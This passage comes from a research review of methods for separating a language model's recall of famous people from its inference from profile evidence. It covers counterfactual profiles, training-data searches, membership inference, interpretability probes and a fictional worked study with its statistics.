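If the altered profile says McCartney likes steak, asking whether he would order steak or mushroom risotto only tests reading, because the model can match the word "steak" in the question to the same word in the profile. To test inference, the researcher has to ask about something that follows from the new preference, such as which gift or restaurant he would prefer.

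| Question | Recall | Copying the profile | Inference from the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he order steak or mushroom risotto? | Risotto | Steak | Steak |
| Would he prefer a meat thermometer or a bean cookbook? | Cookbook | Nothing to copy | Thermometer |
| Would he prefer a meat thermometer or a bean cookbook called *Life After Steak*? | Cookbook | Cookbook | Thermometer |
| Would he rather talk about songwriting or golf? | Songwriting | Nothing to copy | Nothing to infer |

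The title in the third question is meant to mislead a model that only matches words. The last question is a control, because the new diet shouldn't affect the answer. If the model stops choosing songwriting, the odd profile may have disrupted its answers in general, or the model may be treating this Paul McCartney as a different person with the same name.

Some consequences of the profile are too uncertain to use. For example, readers of the profile could reasonably disagree about whether a McCartney who loves steak would still oppose fur farming. The researcher should therefore keep only questions on which several readers give the same answer.

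The direction of the change also matters. Most people eat meat, so this profile moves McCartney towards the popular answer. A model that ignored both his name and his profile could still give that answer and appear to follow the evidence. The researcher should therefore also describe a famous steak lover as a vegetarian, and run the blank prompt on every question.

### Where the method comes from

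Researchers who study question answering call this kind of clash a knowledge conflict. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by entity substitution, replacing the answer wherever it appears in a passage. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. According to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), entity substitution became the most popular way to test systems on conflicting knowledge.

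Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then measured how often it gave the original answer (pₒ) and the substitute (pₛ) after the change, and combined the two in a memorization ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

A ratio of 0 means the model never chose the original answer over the substitute, and a ratio of 1 means it always did.

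Their filter does not establish that the model had memorized the original answer, because the model could have read that answer in the passage. If the model never knew the answer, the altered passage doesn't contradict anything it had memorized. For preferences, a researcher can use a stricter filter by asking the questions with the name alone and reversing only the preferences that the model gets right. Suppose the model answers 100 questions correctly when given only McCartney's name. With the altered profile, it gives the vegetarian answer to 15 of them and the meat-eater's answer to 75, and refuses the other 10. The ratio is 15 / (15 + 75), or about 0.17.

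The main experiments used T5, a model from Google, which Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned on questions that people had typed into Google's search engine. They also tried adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data, so that the model would learn to answer from the passage:

| Questions | Memorization ratio | After training with altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Used in fine-tuning | 29.5% | 2.6% |
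| New, with answers that appeared in fine-tuning | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, with answers that did not appear | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From a different dataset, about news | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The model gave its original answer far more often on familiar material than on unfamiliar material, but even on familiar material it chose the substitute more often. Larger models also gave the original answer more often on familiar questions, with the ratio rising from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

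The plausibility of the replacement also affected whether the model followed the passage. When the researchers replaced a date or number with a name, making the passage nonsensical, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. When they replaced one person with another, it followed the passage more often if the new person was well known, though again mainly on questions close to its training data.

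Editing a passage can also disrupt a model without creating any conflict. Longpre and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Even then, on questions it had previously got right, the model gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. A researcher who reverses preferences should therefore also reword some profiles without changing their meaning, and count how many answers change.

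Third answers were also common after real substitutions, and many of them appeared nowhere in the passage. Told that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated it as "the oiled bird". A preference pair hides such confusion, because a confused model still has to pick one of two answers and will match the profile about half the time. Adding a "cannot tell" option would reveal some of it.

### What the old results imply for current models

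T5 is long out of date, and its percentages are a poor guide to how often a current assistant would follow a false profile. Current models are much larger, and in these experiments larger models had stronger recall. But developers train current models extensively to follow their prompts, and a little training of a similar kind almost eliminated the problem in T5. These effects oppose each other, so researchers need to measure the ratio for each model they test.

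The extra training probably taught T5 to answer from the passage when there was one, and presumably did not erase what the model had learned about the First World War. A model can therefore have a ratio near zero and still have memorized a great deal about the person.

Two of the recent experiments described earlier involved a milder conflict, in which the text was true but pointed away from what the model had memorized. Zheng and colleagues' models got most Supreme Court dissents wrong even with the dissenter's profile, and GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave a famous person's real occupation when Wang and Song's text didn't mention it. Recall can evidently still influence recent models when the prompt gives them other information to use. In both cases, though, the prompt's evidence against the memorized answer was much weaker than a plain statement that McCartney loves steak.

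### Shuffled profiles in WikiPersonas

Tang and colleagues tested wrong profiles on their 50 famous personas. They had fine-tuned Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the preferences of many personas at once, with a prefix about the persona before each question. Some prefixes were just the person's name or an arbitrary ID tag. Others were descriptions, including some that GPT-4 inferred from a few example choices without seeing the name. The researchers then shuffled the prefixes so that each persona's questions came with another persona's prefix.

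The effect of a wrong prefix depended on the type of question. Half of the questions were "personal", ones this particular person might ask an assistant. On these, accuracy was almost as high with a wrong prefix as with the right one. The other half were "divergent" questions, which the researchers chose because people in the same category, such as politicians, would want different answers. On these, accuracy was much lower with the wrong prefix.

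One reason is that even the right description helped little on personal questions. In a related test, the model predicted the preferences of people from a category it had not seen in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned and tested without prefixes was about 55% accurate on personal questions and 52% on divergent ones. With GPT-4's descriptions, accuracy rose to about 61% and 64%. If the right description adds only six points on personal questions, replacing it with the wrong one can't lower accuracy much.

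Many of the personal questions also seem to have an answer that suits almost anyone. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one persona's choices, it also got better at other personas' personal questions, but not at their divergent ones. A model that does well on personal questions when given the wrong description may therefore be relying on popular answers instead of recall.

More surprisingly, a wrong prefix was better than no prefix. The researchers suggest that different personas have some preferences in common. The prefixes also shared wording that the model may have learned to respond to, such as an instruction to cater to "this person". The ID tag had no such wording, and a wrong tag was no better than no prefix.

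A(evidence) − A(blank) includes whatever the model gains from having any profile at all. Researchers could remove that part by adding a stranger's profile as a baseline alongside the four prompts. If accuracy is 60% with the blank prompt, 66% with a stranger's profile and 72% with the person's own, only 6 of the 12 points gained depend on evidence about that person.

However, the researchers replaced the whole prefix each time, so the shuffling never put a name in conflict with the evidence. The shuffling also doesn't show whether the model followed the wrong description. Accuracy could fall just because the model lacked relevant information, since a description of a tennis player is little help in predicting a senator's views on tax.

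Personas in the same category of the dataset share their divergent questions and the possible responses, so one person's preferred response may be another's rejected one. A researcher could therefore put a libertarian's description under a socialist's name and count how often the model picks the libertarian's response. A high count would mean that the model followed the description. This would be a sharper test than measuring a fall in accuracy, which only shows that something was missing.

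### Who decides the right answer?

A common objection to counterfactual profiles is that no steak-loving McCartney exists, so nobody can check what he would prefer. Agreement among human readers about his preferences can partly substitute for that check, but the readers may only share a stereotype about people who eat steak.

Name-evidence swaps avoid this problem if the evidence comes from a real person. Suppose a private citizen has answered a long survey. The researcher puts four of her answers under Hale's name and has the model predict her answer to a fifth question, on which Hale's known answer differs from hers. The researcher can then check the prediction against her real answer.

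The evidence should come from a private citizen because a model could recognize another famous person's choices. If Hale's name appears above Bernie Sanders's choices, a model might identify Sanders and recall his answer. It would then appear to have followed the evidence even though it had relied on recall.

### When the model has good reason to ignore the profile

A model that still chooses the bean cookbook for McCartney may be behaving sensibly. The prompt contains two sentences about steak, while the training data probably contained thousands of reports that he doesn't eat meat. Longpre and colleagues note that sticking to the original answer can give a system some protection when somebody plants an obviously false claim in its sources. A high memorization ratio is therefore a problem for the evaluation even when the model is behaving sensibly.

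A model may also follow the profile without changing its prediction about the real person. It could treat the prompt as fiction, or treat this Paul McCartney as an accountant who shares the singer's name.

Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing changes that could easily have happened. A new opinion on licensing tattooists is far more believable for Hale than a sudden conversion to socialism. Researchers can also date the change after the training cutoff and give a reason for it, such as the accident at the hairdresser's, so that it is compatible with everything the model has memorized.

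Researchers can also present the same profile in two ways, once as fact and once as an explicit hypothetical. Suppose the model gives the answer expected of a meat-eater 90% of the time when the prompt asks it to imagine that McCartney eats steak, but only 60% of the time when the prompt presents this as fact. The model can work out what the profile implies, so the 30-point difference probably comes from its memory that the real McCartney is a vegetarian. If both figures are near 60%, the model may instead be bad at inferring preferences.

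### Overriding recall does not make it irrelevant

Even if a model follows almost every counterfactual profile, recall may still affect its score in the ordinary test, where the profile is true. The model may use both the profile and what it recalls about the person, following the profile over recall only when the profile's evidence is strong enough.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and rises as p approaches 100%. Assume that the name and the evidence each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of an answer. Suppose recall from the real person's name adds 2, an invented name adds 0, four example choices that only hint at the answer together add 1, and a blunt statement such as "he loves steak" adds 4.

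In the counterfactual test, the blunt statement works against recall, so the log-odds of following the profile are 4 − 2 = 2, or a probability of 88%. In the ordinary test, the hints and recall favour the same answer, and their sum is 1 + 2 = 3, or 95%. The table compares these with the results for an invented name:

| Evidence in the prompt | Invented name | Famous name |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt statement that contradicts the famous person's real preference | 98% | 88% |
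| Four hints that fit the famous person's real preference | 73% | 95% |

Recall raises accuracy from 73% to 95% in the ordinary test, but a researcher who saw only the 88% might decide that it hardly matters. Real models may combine recall and the profile in more complicated ways, but the same problem arises whenever the counterfactual evidence is stronger than the evidence in the main test. So if the main test uses example choices, the researcher should reverse those choices instead of switching to blunt statements.

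In both rows, the invented name provides a baseline for how far the model follows the evidence when it has nothing to recall. Any difference with the famous name is due to recall or some other association with the name. Without the invented name, the researcher couldn't tell whether the missing 12% in the counterfactual test came from recall or from ordinary mistakes.

This comparison works only if the two profiles are equally detailed. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (2026), a paper on role-playing, builds famous and invented characters from one 38-field template, under the same constraints, and tests them in both single-question interviews and longer conversations. A similar template for senators would prevent Hale from getting a detailed profile while his invented counterpart gets only a party and a state.

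### Changing only part of the profile

A researcher can also reverse some of the evidence and leave the rest. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a test of this kind with factual questions, where a system had several passages to read and the researchers altered a growing share of them:

| Passages altered | Original answer | Substitute answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
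| 50% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 68.1% |

The system never gave the original answer when every passage was altered, but it favored that answer by 18 points when the passages were evenly split between original and altered. A researcher who tested only the fully altered version would have missed this preference and might have concluded that the system always follows the evidence. What the system had memorized may have influenced its answers when the evidence was mixed. Another possible explanation is that the substitutions made the altered passages read less naturally.

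The researcher could reverse one, two, three or all four of Hale's example choices and repeat the test under an invented name. If the model changed its prediction after two reversals for the invented senator but only after four for Hale, that would be consistent with recall supporting its usual prediction for Hale.

Reversing a single choice can also show whether the model links related preferences. If Hale now wants to keep farm subsidies, he probably also supports cheap crop insurance, but his views on phone records needn't change. A model that infers from the evidence should therefore change only its crop insurance prediction. If it changes neither prediction, it may be recalling Hale's real views, or it may not link subsidies with crop insurance. Running the same profile under the invented name helps distinguish these explanations. If the model predicts support for crop insurance under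 that name but not under Hale's, it can link the two preferences, but something it associates with Hale's name is stopping it from doing so.

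## Can training data or model internals show that an answer was recalled?

Changing a name or a profile in the prompt gives only indirect evidence of what a model learned in pretraining. With some open models, researchers can also examine the pretraining text or the numbers the model computes as it processes the prompt. Developers of commercial models rarely allow either, so most of this work uses smaller models.

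### Searching the training text

The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models on Dolma, a public collection of text that anyone can search. A researcher could search Dolma for documents that mention both Senator Hale and phone records, then check whether they state his position. Repeating this for each preference pair would separate the opinions documented in Dolma from the rest. If OLMo gets 84% of the documented ones right from his name alone and 66% of the others, recall could explain the gap.

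However, journalists write most about issues that divide the parties, and a model can often predict a senator's answers on those issues from a party label. Asking the same questions about an invented senator from Hale's party would show how much of the gap comes from such predictions.

A matching document in the training data does not prove that the model used it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models for research on memorization and added known texts at different stages of pretraining. The finished model had not memorized texts that were added only during the first quarter of pretraining, although a search of the training data would still have found every copy. Even a model that has memorized an article about Hale may have predicted his answer from his party or from the evidence in the prompt.

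A search can also miss the document that mattered. A local newspaper might write that "the former dentist wants judges to sign off before police see call logs", which contains neither Hale's name nor the words "phone records". Models can learn from such paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained some models on differently worded versions of the same biographies instead of identical copies. With many versions, the larger of these models recalled facts from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. Newspapers mostly paraphrase famous people's opinions, so a search for exact sentences could miss much of the relevant text.

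### Comparing a model's leanings with its training text

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the opinions in five public training collections. The researchers searched each collection for keywords from each case and found, for example, 206 documents in Dolma for a case about lethal injection. Llama3-70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with the researchers' own on 80 documents they rated by hand. To measure the models' opinions, the researchers used questions from a public opinion survey and collected 30 answers per case from each of eight models.

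The answers of two OLMo models correlated with the ratings of documents in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with those of the people surveyed. This pattern would be expected if models absorb opinions from their training text.

But the correlation was not specific to each model's own training text. Only the OLMo models had been trained on exactly the collection that the researchers searched. GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other collections, although OpenAI has not said what it trained GPT-4o on. The collections probably contain similar opinions because they all draw heavily on the web, so a model's answers could correlate with a collection it was not trained on.

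The study also measured the models' own leanings rather than their predictions about other people. A researcher could adapt it by rating documents for Hale's position. Documents that get his position wrong could be the most informative. Suppose several articles in Dolma mistakenly report that Hale voted to keep farm subsidies. If OLMo repeats the mistake, it probably recalled the answer, because neither his party nor his other views would suggest it.

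### Inserting invented people at random

Documented opinions differ from undocumented ones in ways that no search can correct for. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random what their models were trained on. They trained pairs of models on the same English text and added material for one model in each pair, including short biographies of invented people such as Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. Each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

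The number of copies was random, so people with 64 copies were on average no easier to guess than people with none. If a model is more accurate about them, the extra copies are the reason. The added material made up at most 0.08% of the training text and did not lower the models' scores on general tests.

The model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), could complete a biography almost perfectly when the training data included 16 copies of it and the prompt contained the preceding details. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the name. With the same number of copies, a model trained on five times as much text memorized less, and a larger model memorized more. Models memorized some kinds of detail better than others from the same biography, so finding an article about Hale in the training data does not show which of his opinions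 the model learned from it.

The extra details in the prompt seem to have helped the model recall the rest. Some of the missing details, such as dates of birth, were random, so the model could not have inferred them. In a test of preferences, Hale's profile could similarly help the model recall his answer to the next question if the profile resembles an article the model has read. The difference A(name, evidence) − A(name) would then include some recall, even though it is supposed to measure what the model gains from the evidence.

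Wei and colleagues came closest to studying preferences when they used chats in which people had played assigned personas. They inserted the chats into the training data under random usernames but left out the persona descriptions. Given a username, the models were barely better than chance at picking that user's persona from ten. In the reverse task, after training on 64 copies of the chats, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username for a persona up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The model had evidently learned something about these users that the first test did not reveal. A poor score when a model is given only a name is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to recall.

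Researchers could apply this design to preferences by inventing senators, giving them the opinions of real survey respondents, and varying how many copies of each senator's opinions the training text contains. For senators with no copies, the model could only infer or guess the next answer from four example choices. If accuracy was 68% for those senators and 90% for senators with 64 copies, the extra 22 percentage points would come from recall.

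The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Hubble took about 200,000 hours on specialized chips, even though its largest training set was only about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's. Repeated biographies of an invented person also differ from decades of news about a real senator, so the number of copies needed for memorization in Hubble is weak evidence of how many articles a commercial model would need.

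### Models trained only up to a set date

Researchers can also control what a model can recall by training it only on text from before a chosen date. Finance researchers have built several such models to test forecasts on past events. One of them, which Gao and colleagues attribute to Kelly and colleagues, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens filtered by date.

If a model's training text ends in 2015, it can't recall a vote that Hale cast in 2018. Researchers could test it on a decade of later votes instead of the few that senators have cast since a commercial model's cutoff. They would also have many more cases where a senator changed position. If they had a separate version for each year, they could compare models trained just before and just after Hale first discussed an issue.

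Estimates from finance vary on how much recall helps. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by He and colleagues in which date-limited models predicted share returns about as profitably as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that recall helped the ordinary model only a little. But it also cites Benhenda, who found that the returns from a DeepSeek model's predictions fell by about 22 percentage points after its training cutoff. Both results concern share prices, and neither shows how much recall helps a model predict a senator's opinions.

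Date-limited models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones, because training a large model from scratch for each date would be extremely expensive. If a small model trained on text up to 2015 predicts Hale's later votes worse than a commercial model does, it may just be worse at inference. A fair comparison needs two models of the same size and design. Researchers must also check the dates on the training text, since a page dated 2015 may contain later edits.

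### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

When the training text isn't public, researchers can try to guess whether it included a particular document, which is called membership inference. Most methods use the probability that the model assigns to each word, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. The simplest method averages these probabilities over the whole document. Another, Min-K%++, concentrates on the least likely words.

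Hubble is a good test of these methods because the researchers know exactly which biographies each model was trained on. The table shows how well two methods worked on the largest model, measured by AUC. Here, AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher familiarity score to a biography from the training text than to one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Copies in the training text | Average over all words | Min-K%++ |
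|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.686 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.892 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

Membership inference could therefore probably detect a speech that hundreds of websites copied, where a researcher hardly needs it, but would probably miss a lone article about Hale's views on tattooists.

The methods can also look better than they are when researchers compare texts from before and after a cutoff. Newer texts mention newer events, so a method can tell the two groups apart without detecting anything about the model's memory. Comparing Hale's statements from before and after a cutoff would have the same problem.

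Roy and colleagues tried to remove memorized forecasts from a trading strategy and reported in March 2026 that this improved returns. They withdrew the claim after finding mistakes in their analysis. For example, they had deducted trading costs from the comparison strategies but not from their own.

One problem was circularity. The researchers counted a date as part of a model's training data if it fell before the model's cutoff, and their memorization score included the date's distance from that cutoff. This part of the score separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, because the researchers had used the same cutoff to define the groups.

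The other problem appeared when they held the date fixed and tried to identify which of seven models had it in their training period. The raw scores gave AUCs of up to 0.99, but mostly because some models assign higher probability than others to almost any text. Once the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about what guessing would give. To test whether a model was trained on Hale's speech, a researcher should compare its score with the same model's scores for similar speeches it can't have been trained on.

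Like a corpus search, even perfect membership inference would show only that the speech was in the training data. The model might still have answered without using it.

### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied these activations in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that represents each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and many respond to a recognizable topic or property.

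They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name and calculated a score for every feature:

separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

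A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the first rate minus the second. For features that detect unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that worked for all four categories, the researchers chose those with the highest minimum score across them. One responded to names such as LeBron James, and another responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

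To switch a feature on, the researchers added a multiple of its direction, d, to the activations, x:

new x = x + α · d

Turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question the researchers asked about unknown names, and also one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the model drew on the name, which is normally how they retrieve facts about it.

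A researcher could use such features to check whether a model recognizes Hale but not a county councillor, without relying on its self-reports. They may be less useful for anonymized profiles, because Ferrando and colleagues found them using names, and a description without a name might not activate them.

Switching on the "unknown" feature at Hale's name would be a more direct test. If the model's accuracy then fell to its level for an invented senator with the same evidence, the model had probably been using something it recalled about Hale. But the model might refuse to answer, and changing the activations this much could also impair its reasoning. Switching on random features, as Ferrando and colleagues did, would provide a comparison.

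Even then, a model can recognize Hale without having learned his opinion on phone records.

### Reading opinions from activations

To look for opinions inside a language model, researchers train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something from the language model's activations. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang studied how well models represent the opinions of 22 demographic groups. Estimates from inside the models were 52% to 66% closer to people's survey answers than the models' outputs. They also found features for particular groups, and changing these features moved the outputs towards or away from a group's answers.

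Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, found a similar but less consistent pattern for voting in six national elections. They gave seven models descriptions of voters and measured how strongly each description activated the parts of the model associated with each party. These measurements often matched election surveys better than the models' answers did, though this varied by country, party and the details in each description.

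A name-only test may therefore miss some of what a model has absorbed about opinions. But a probe also learns from its training examples, so one trained on Hale's known positions may reproduce them even if the model had not learned them. Researchers should train the probe on other politicians and include invented senators from Hale's party to check for stereotypes.

Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on the model's answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested this with 169 combinations of demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus. In parts of the open model Mistral-7B, groups with similar survey answers had similar activations. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of the predictions' average error. This is a preprint by one researcher, mostly about one fairly old model,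 so the figure may not apply to current ones. The result still shows why a researcher who finds Hale's opinion in the activations also has to change those activations and see whether the prediction changes.

### Opinions of individual politicians

Some researchers have looked inside models for information about individual politicians, mostly their general ideology. Robbani reports that Kim and colleagues located political ideology in particular parts of a model and checked it against individual legislators' voting scores. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on data about Congress and found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B that could steer what the model wrote. Neither result shows whether a model recalled Hale's opinion on phone records or guessed it from his party.

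For *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected documented positions of US public figures. They kept only the 2,178 positions, held by 261 figures, that their test models could give correctly when prompted with the figure's name and the issue. They treated these positions as recalled, although many of them are easy to guess from the figure's party. They then tried to make the models output the opposite position, using eight methods that changed either the weights or the activations.

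The edits often changed little beyond the stated position. After one edit, a Mistral model wrote that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, and then that she advocates gun control. The edit had evidently changed the opinion the model attributed to her, but not the related facts it had learned about her. The four prompts can't distinguish a change in the stated opinion from a change in the related facts.

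Reversing a model's stored record of Hale's opinion would be a poor test of whether the model had relied on that record. The edit might teach the model a new answer, which it would give no matter how it had reached the old one. Deleting the record would be a better test, because a model that had inferred the answer from other evidence should still get it right.

But current methods do not delete information cleanly. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for removing some of Hubble's inserted biographies, and all three also damaged the model's memory of biographies the researchers wanted to keep. If accuracy fell after researchers deleted Hale's opinion on phone records, they would need to check that the model could still predict his other opinions, and those of strangers.

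A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that used any of these methods to separate recall from inference when a model predicts one person's preferences from evidence. A first attempt could use existing data by searching Dolma for the positions that Cao and colleagues documented and testing OLMo on them.

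## How can the controls be combined in one study?

Few researchers can inspect a commercial model's training data or activations, but anyone can combine the controls that don't need this access. Each control rules out some of the five ways a model can reach a right answer. In the table, "both kinds of recall" means recalling the opinion itself and recalling other facts about the person.

| Control | Holds fixed | Rules out | Leaves open | Main cost |
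|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | Question and answers | Both kinds of recall, stereotype, inference | Majority answer | Some models default to one answer |
| Name-only prompt | Person and question | Inference | Both kinds of recall, stereotype, majority answer | Refusals can look like ignorance |
| Evidence-only prompt | Evidence and question | Both kinds of recall, unless the model re-identifies the person | Stereotype, majority answer, inference | Needs a separate recognition test |
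| Rewritten profile | Person and question | The same, more reliably | Stereotype, majority answer, inference | Can remove useful evidence |
| Matched obscure people | Topics and amount of evidence | Both kinds of recall | Stereotype, majority answer, inference | New labels and imperfect matches |
| Newly prominent people | Job and party | Both kinds of recall, if they had no earlier public record | Stereotype, majority answer, inference | Few people, and newer models may know them |
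| Opinions from after the cutoff | Person | Recalling the opinion | Recalling other facts, stereotype, majority answer, inference | Few questions, many of them routine |
| Counterfactual profile | Name and question | Both kinds of recall, when the model follows the profile | Stereotype, inference, sometimes majority answer | No real person to check against |
| Search of the training data | Prompt | Nothing by itself | All five | Needs public training data |
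| Suppressing recognition inside the model | Prompt | Both kinds of recall, if the answer survives | Stereotype, majority answer, inference | Needs an open model and may damage it |

No row leaves inference as the only open route, so researchers have to compare results from several controls.

A single control can also miss recall completely. Wang and Song used some texts that left out a famous person's occupation and others that contradicted what the models had memorized, for example by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes recalled the missing occupation, but no model ever answered with the person's real details when the text contradicted them. A researcher who used only the contradictory texts, which work like counterfactual profiles, would have found no recall.

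### A worked example

The following study and its numbers are fictional. Researchers test one model on 50 US senators and 50 state legislators whom the model doesn't recognize. Each legislator matches a senator in party and voting record. Each person has 100 preference pairs, and the evidence is a short profile of the person's other views.

The instructions are the same in every prompt, because their wording can affect how much a model relies on recall. When Wang and Song promised GPT-5.6 Luna a bonus for every specific answer, it gave the famous person's occupation, which the prompt did not mention, about 29% of the time instead of 17%.

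| Group | Blank | Name only | Evidence only | Name with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 58% | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| State legislators | 58% | 58% | 64% | 64% |

A study that tested only senators, with their names and profiles, would report 84% accuracy. For people unfamiliar to the model, accuracy is 64%, only six points higher than with no information about them. It may be even lower for ordinary users, whose views are probably less consistent than legislators' views.

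The value of the evidence depends on where the researchers measure it:

- With the senators' names in the prompt, the evidence adds 84 − 80 = 4 points.
- With their names hidden, it adds 70 − 58 = 12 points.
- For the legislators, it adds 64 − 58 = 6 points, with or without the name.

The first figure is low because of a ceiling effect: the model reaches 80% from the name alone, which leaves the evidence less room to improve the result. The legislators' 6 points are the best estimate of what the evidence would add for a stranger.

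Tang and colleagues recognized part of this problem in WikiPersonas, where they treated the name prefix as an upper bound because it wouldn't work for users who aren't famous. But they assumed that results from descriptions written without the name would carry over to other people, though they acknowledged that the questions and preferences might be specific to famous people. Peng and Chen likewise expect results from characters with hidden names to generalize to little-known people. In the fictional study, this assumption would overestimate accuracy by six points, because the model scores 70% on senators with hidden names and 64% on legislators.

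### Explaining the gap between 12 and 6

The evidence may help more with the senators because the model recognizes some of them from their profiles. To check, the researchers rewrite the senators' profiles until the model seldom recognizes anyone, and accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. If the few senators it still recognizes don't affect accuracy, recognition added at most 5 percentage points.

Re-identification added less than 5 points if the rewriting also removed useful evidence, as anonymization did in the earnings calls that Wu, Yang and colleagues studied. The researchers can estimate this loss by rewriting the legislators' profiles in the same way. Suppose accuracy falls from 64% to 62%. The model never recognized the legislators, so the 2-point drop reflects lost evidence. If the senators' profiles lost about as much, re-identification added about 5 − 2 = 3 points.

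That explains half of the six-point gap. With the rewritten profiles, evidence adds 7 points for senators and 4 for legislators, so 3 points of the gap remain. They may remain because senators have more consistent views or because their labels contain fewer errors. Without the legislators' rewritten profiles, the researchers might have attributed 5 of the 6 points to re-identification.

An average score also doesn't show which answers the evidence changed. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters from 40 stories. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also ran the model without the character's personality and goals, but kept the name, location and factual memories. In three out of four decisions, the model's default was already about as forceful or cautious as the character required. Adding the personality and goals demonstrably changed the outcome in fewer than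 one in five.

Researchers can do the same with preference pairs by counting the questions the model gets wrong with the blank prompt and right with the evidence. A gain of 12 points could mean 12 new right answers per 100 questions, or 20 new right answers and 8 new mistakes. Many new mistakes may mean the model is applying a stereotype too broadly.

### How certain is the difference?

The gap between 12 and 6 could be partly luck, because the evidence helps more with some people than with others. Suppose the gain per person has a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of people to another, is then:

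SE = √(15²/50 + 15²/50) = 3 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 0 to 12 points. If the true difference is 6 points, a study of this size has about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 98 people in each group.

This calculation uses a sample size of 50 people per group, although each group has 5,000 questions. If the model recognizes Senator Hale, it will probably do better on most of his questions, so 100 answers about him contain less information than one answer about each of 100 senators. The researchers also want to draw conclusions about people they didn't test, and the certainty of those conclusions depends on how much the gain varies from person to person. Treating every question as independent would give a standard error of about 1.4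 points and make the six-point gap look much more certain than it is.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Repeated trials on the same items can also make results look more certain than they are. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), which tests whether a model can play someone who has never heard of an item, reports 145,560 trials on only 404 items.

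Adding people reduces the standard error more than adding questions does. Doubling the number of people would lower it from 3.0 to 2.1 points, while doubling the questions to 200 per person would lower it only to about 2.8.

Matching can help as well. If evidence that is useful for a senator also tends to be useful for the matched legislator, the researchers can calculate the difference within each pair:

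SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors for the two groups, here about 2.1 points each, and r is the correlation between the gains within pairs. With r = 0.3, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.0 to about 2.5 points. Miller recommends this method for comparing two models on the same questions.

These formulas assume that averages follow a bell curve, an assumption that is less reliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 50 pairs is far fewer. One alternative is to swap the labels "senator" and "legislator" at random within each pair, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If random swaps often produce a gap of six points or more, the observed gap is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. Wang and Song used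 another method, resampling each famous person together with the matched control names.

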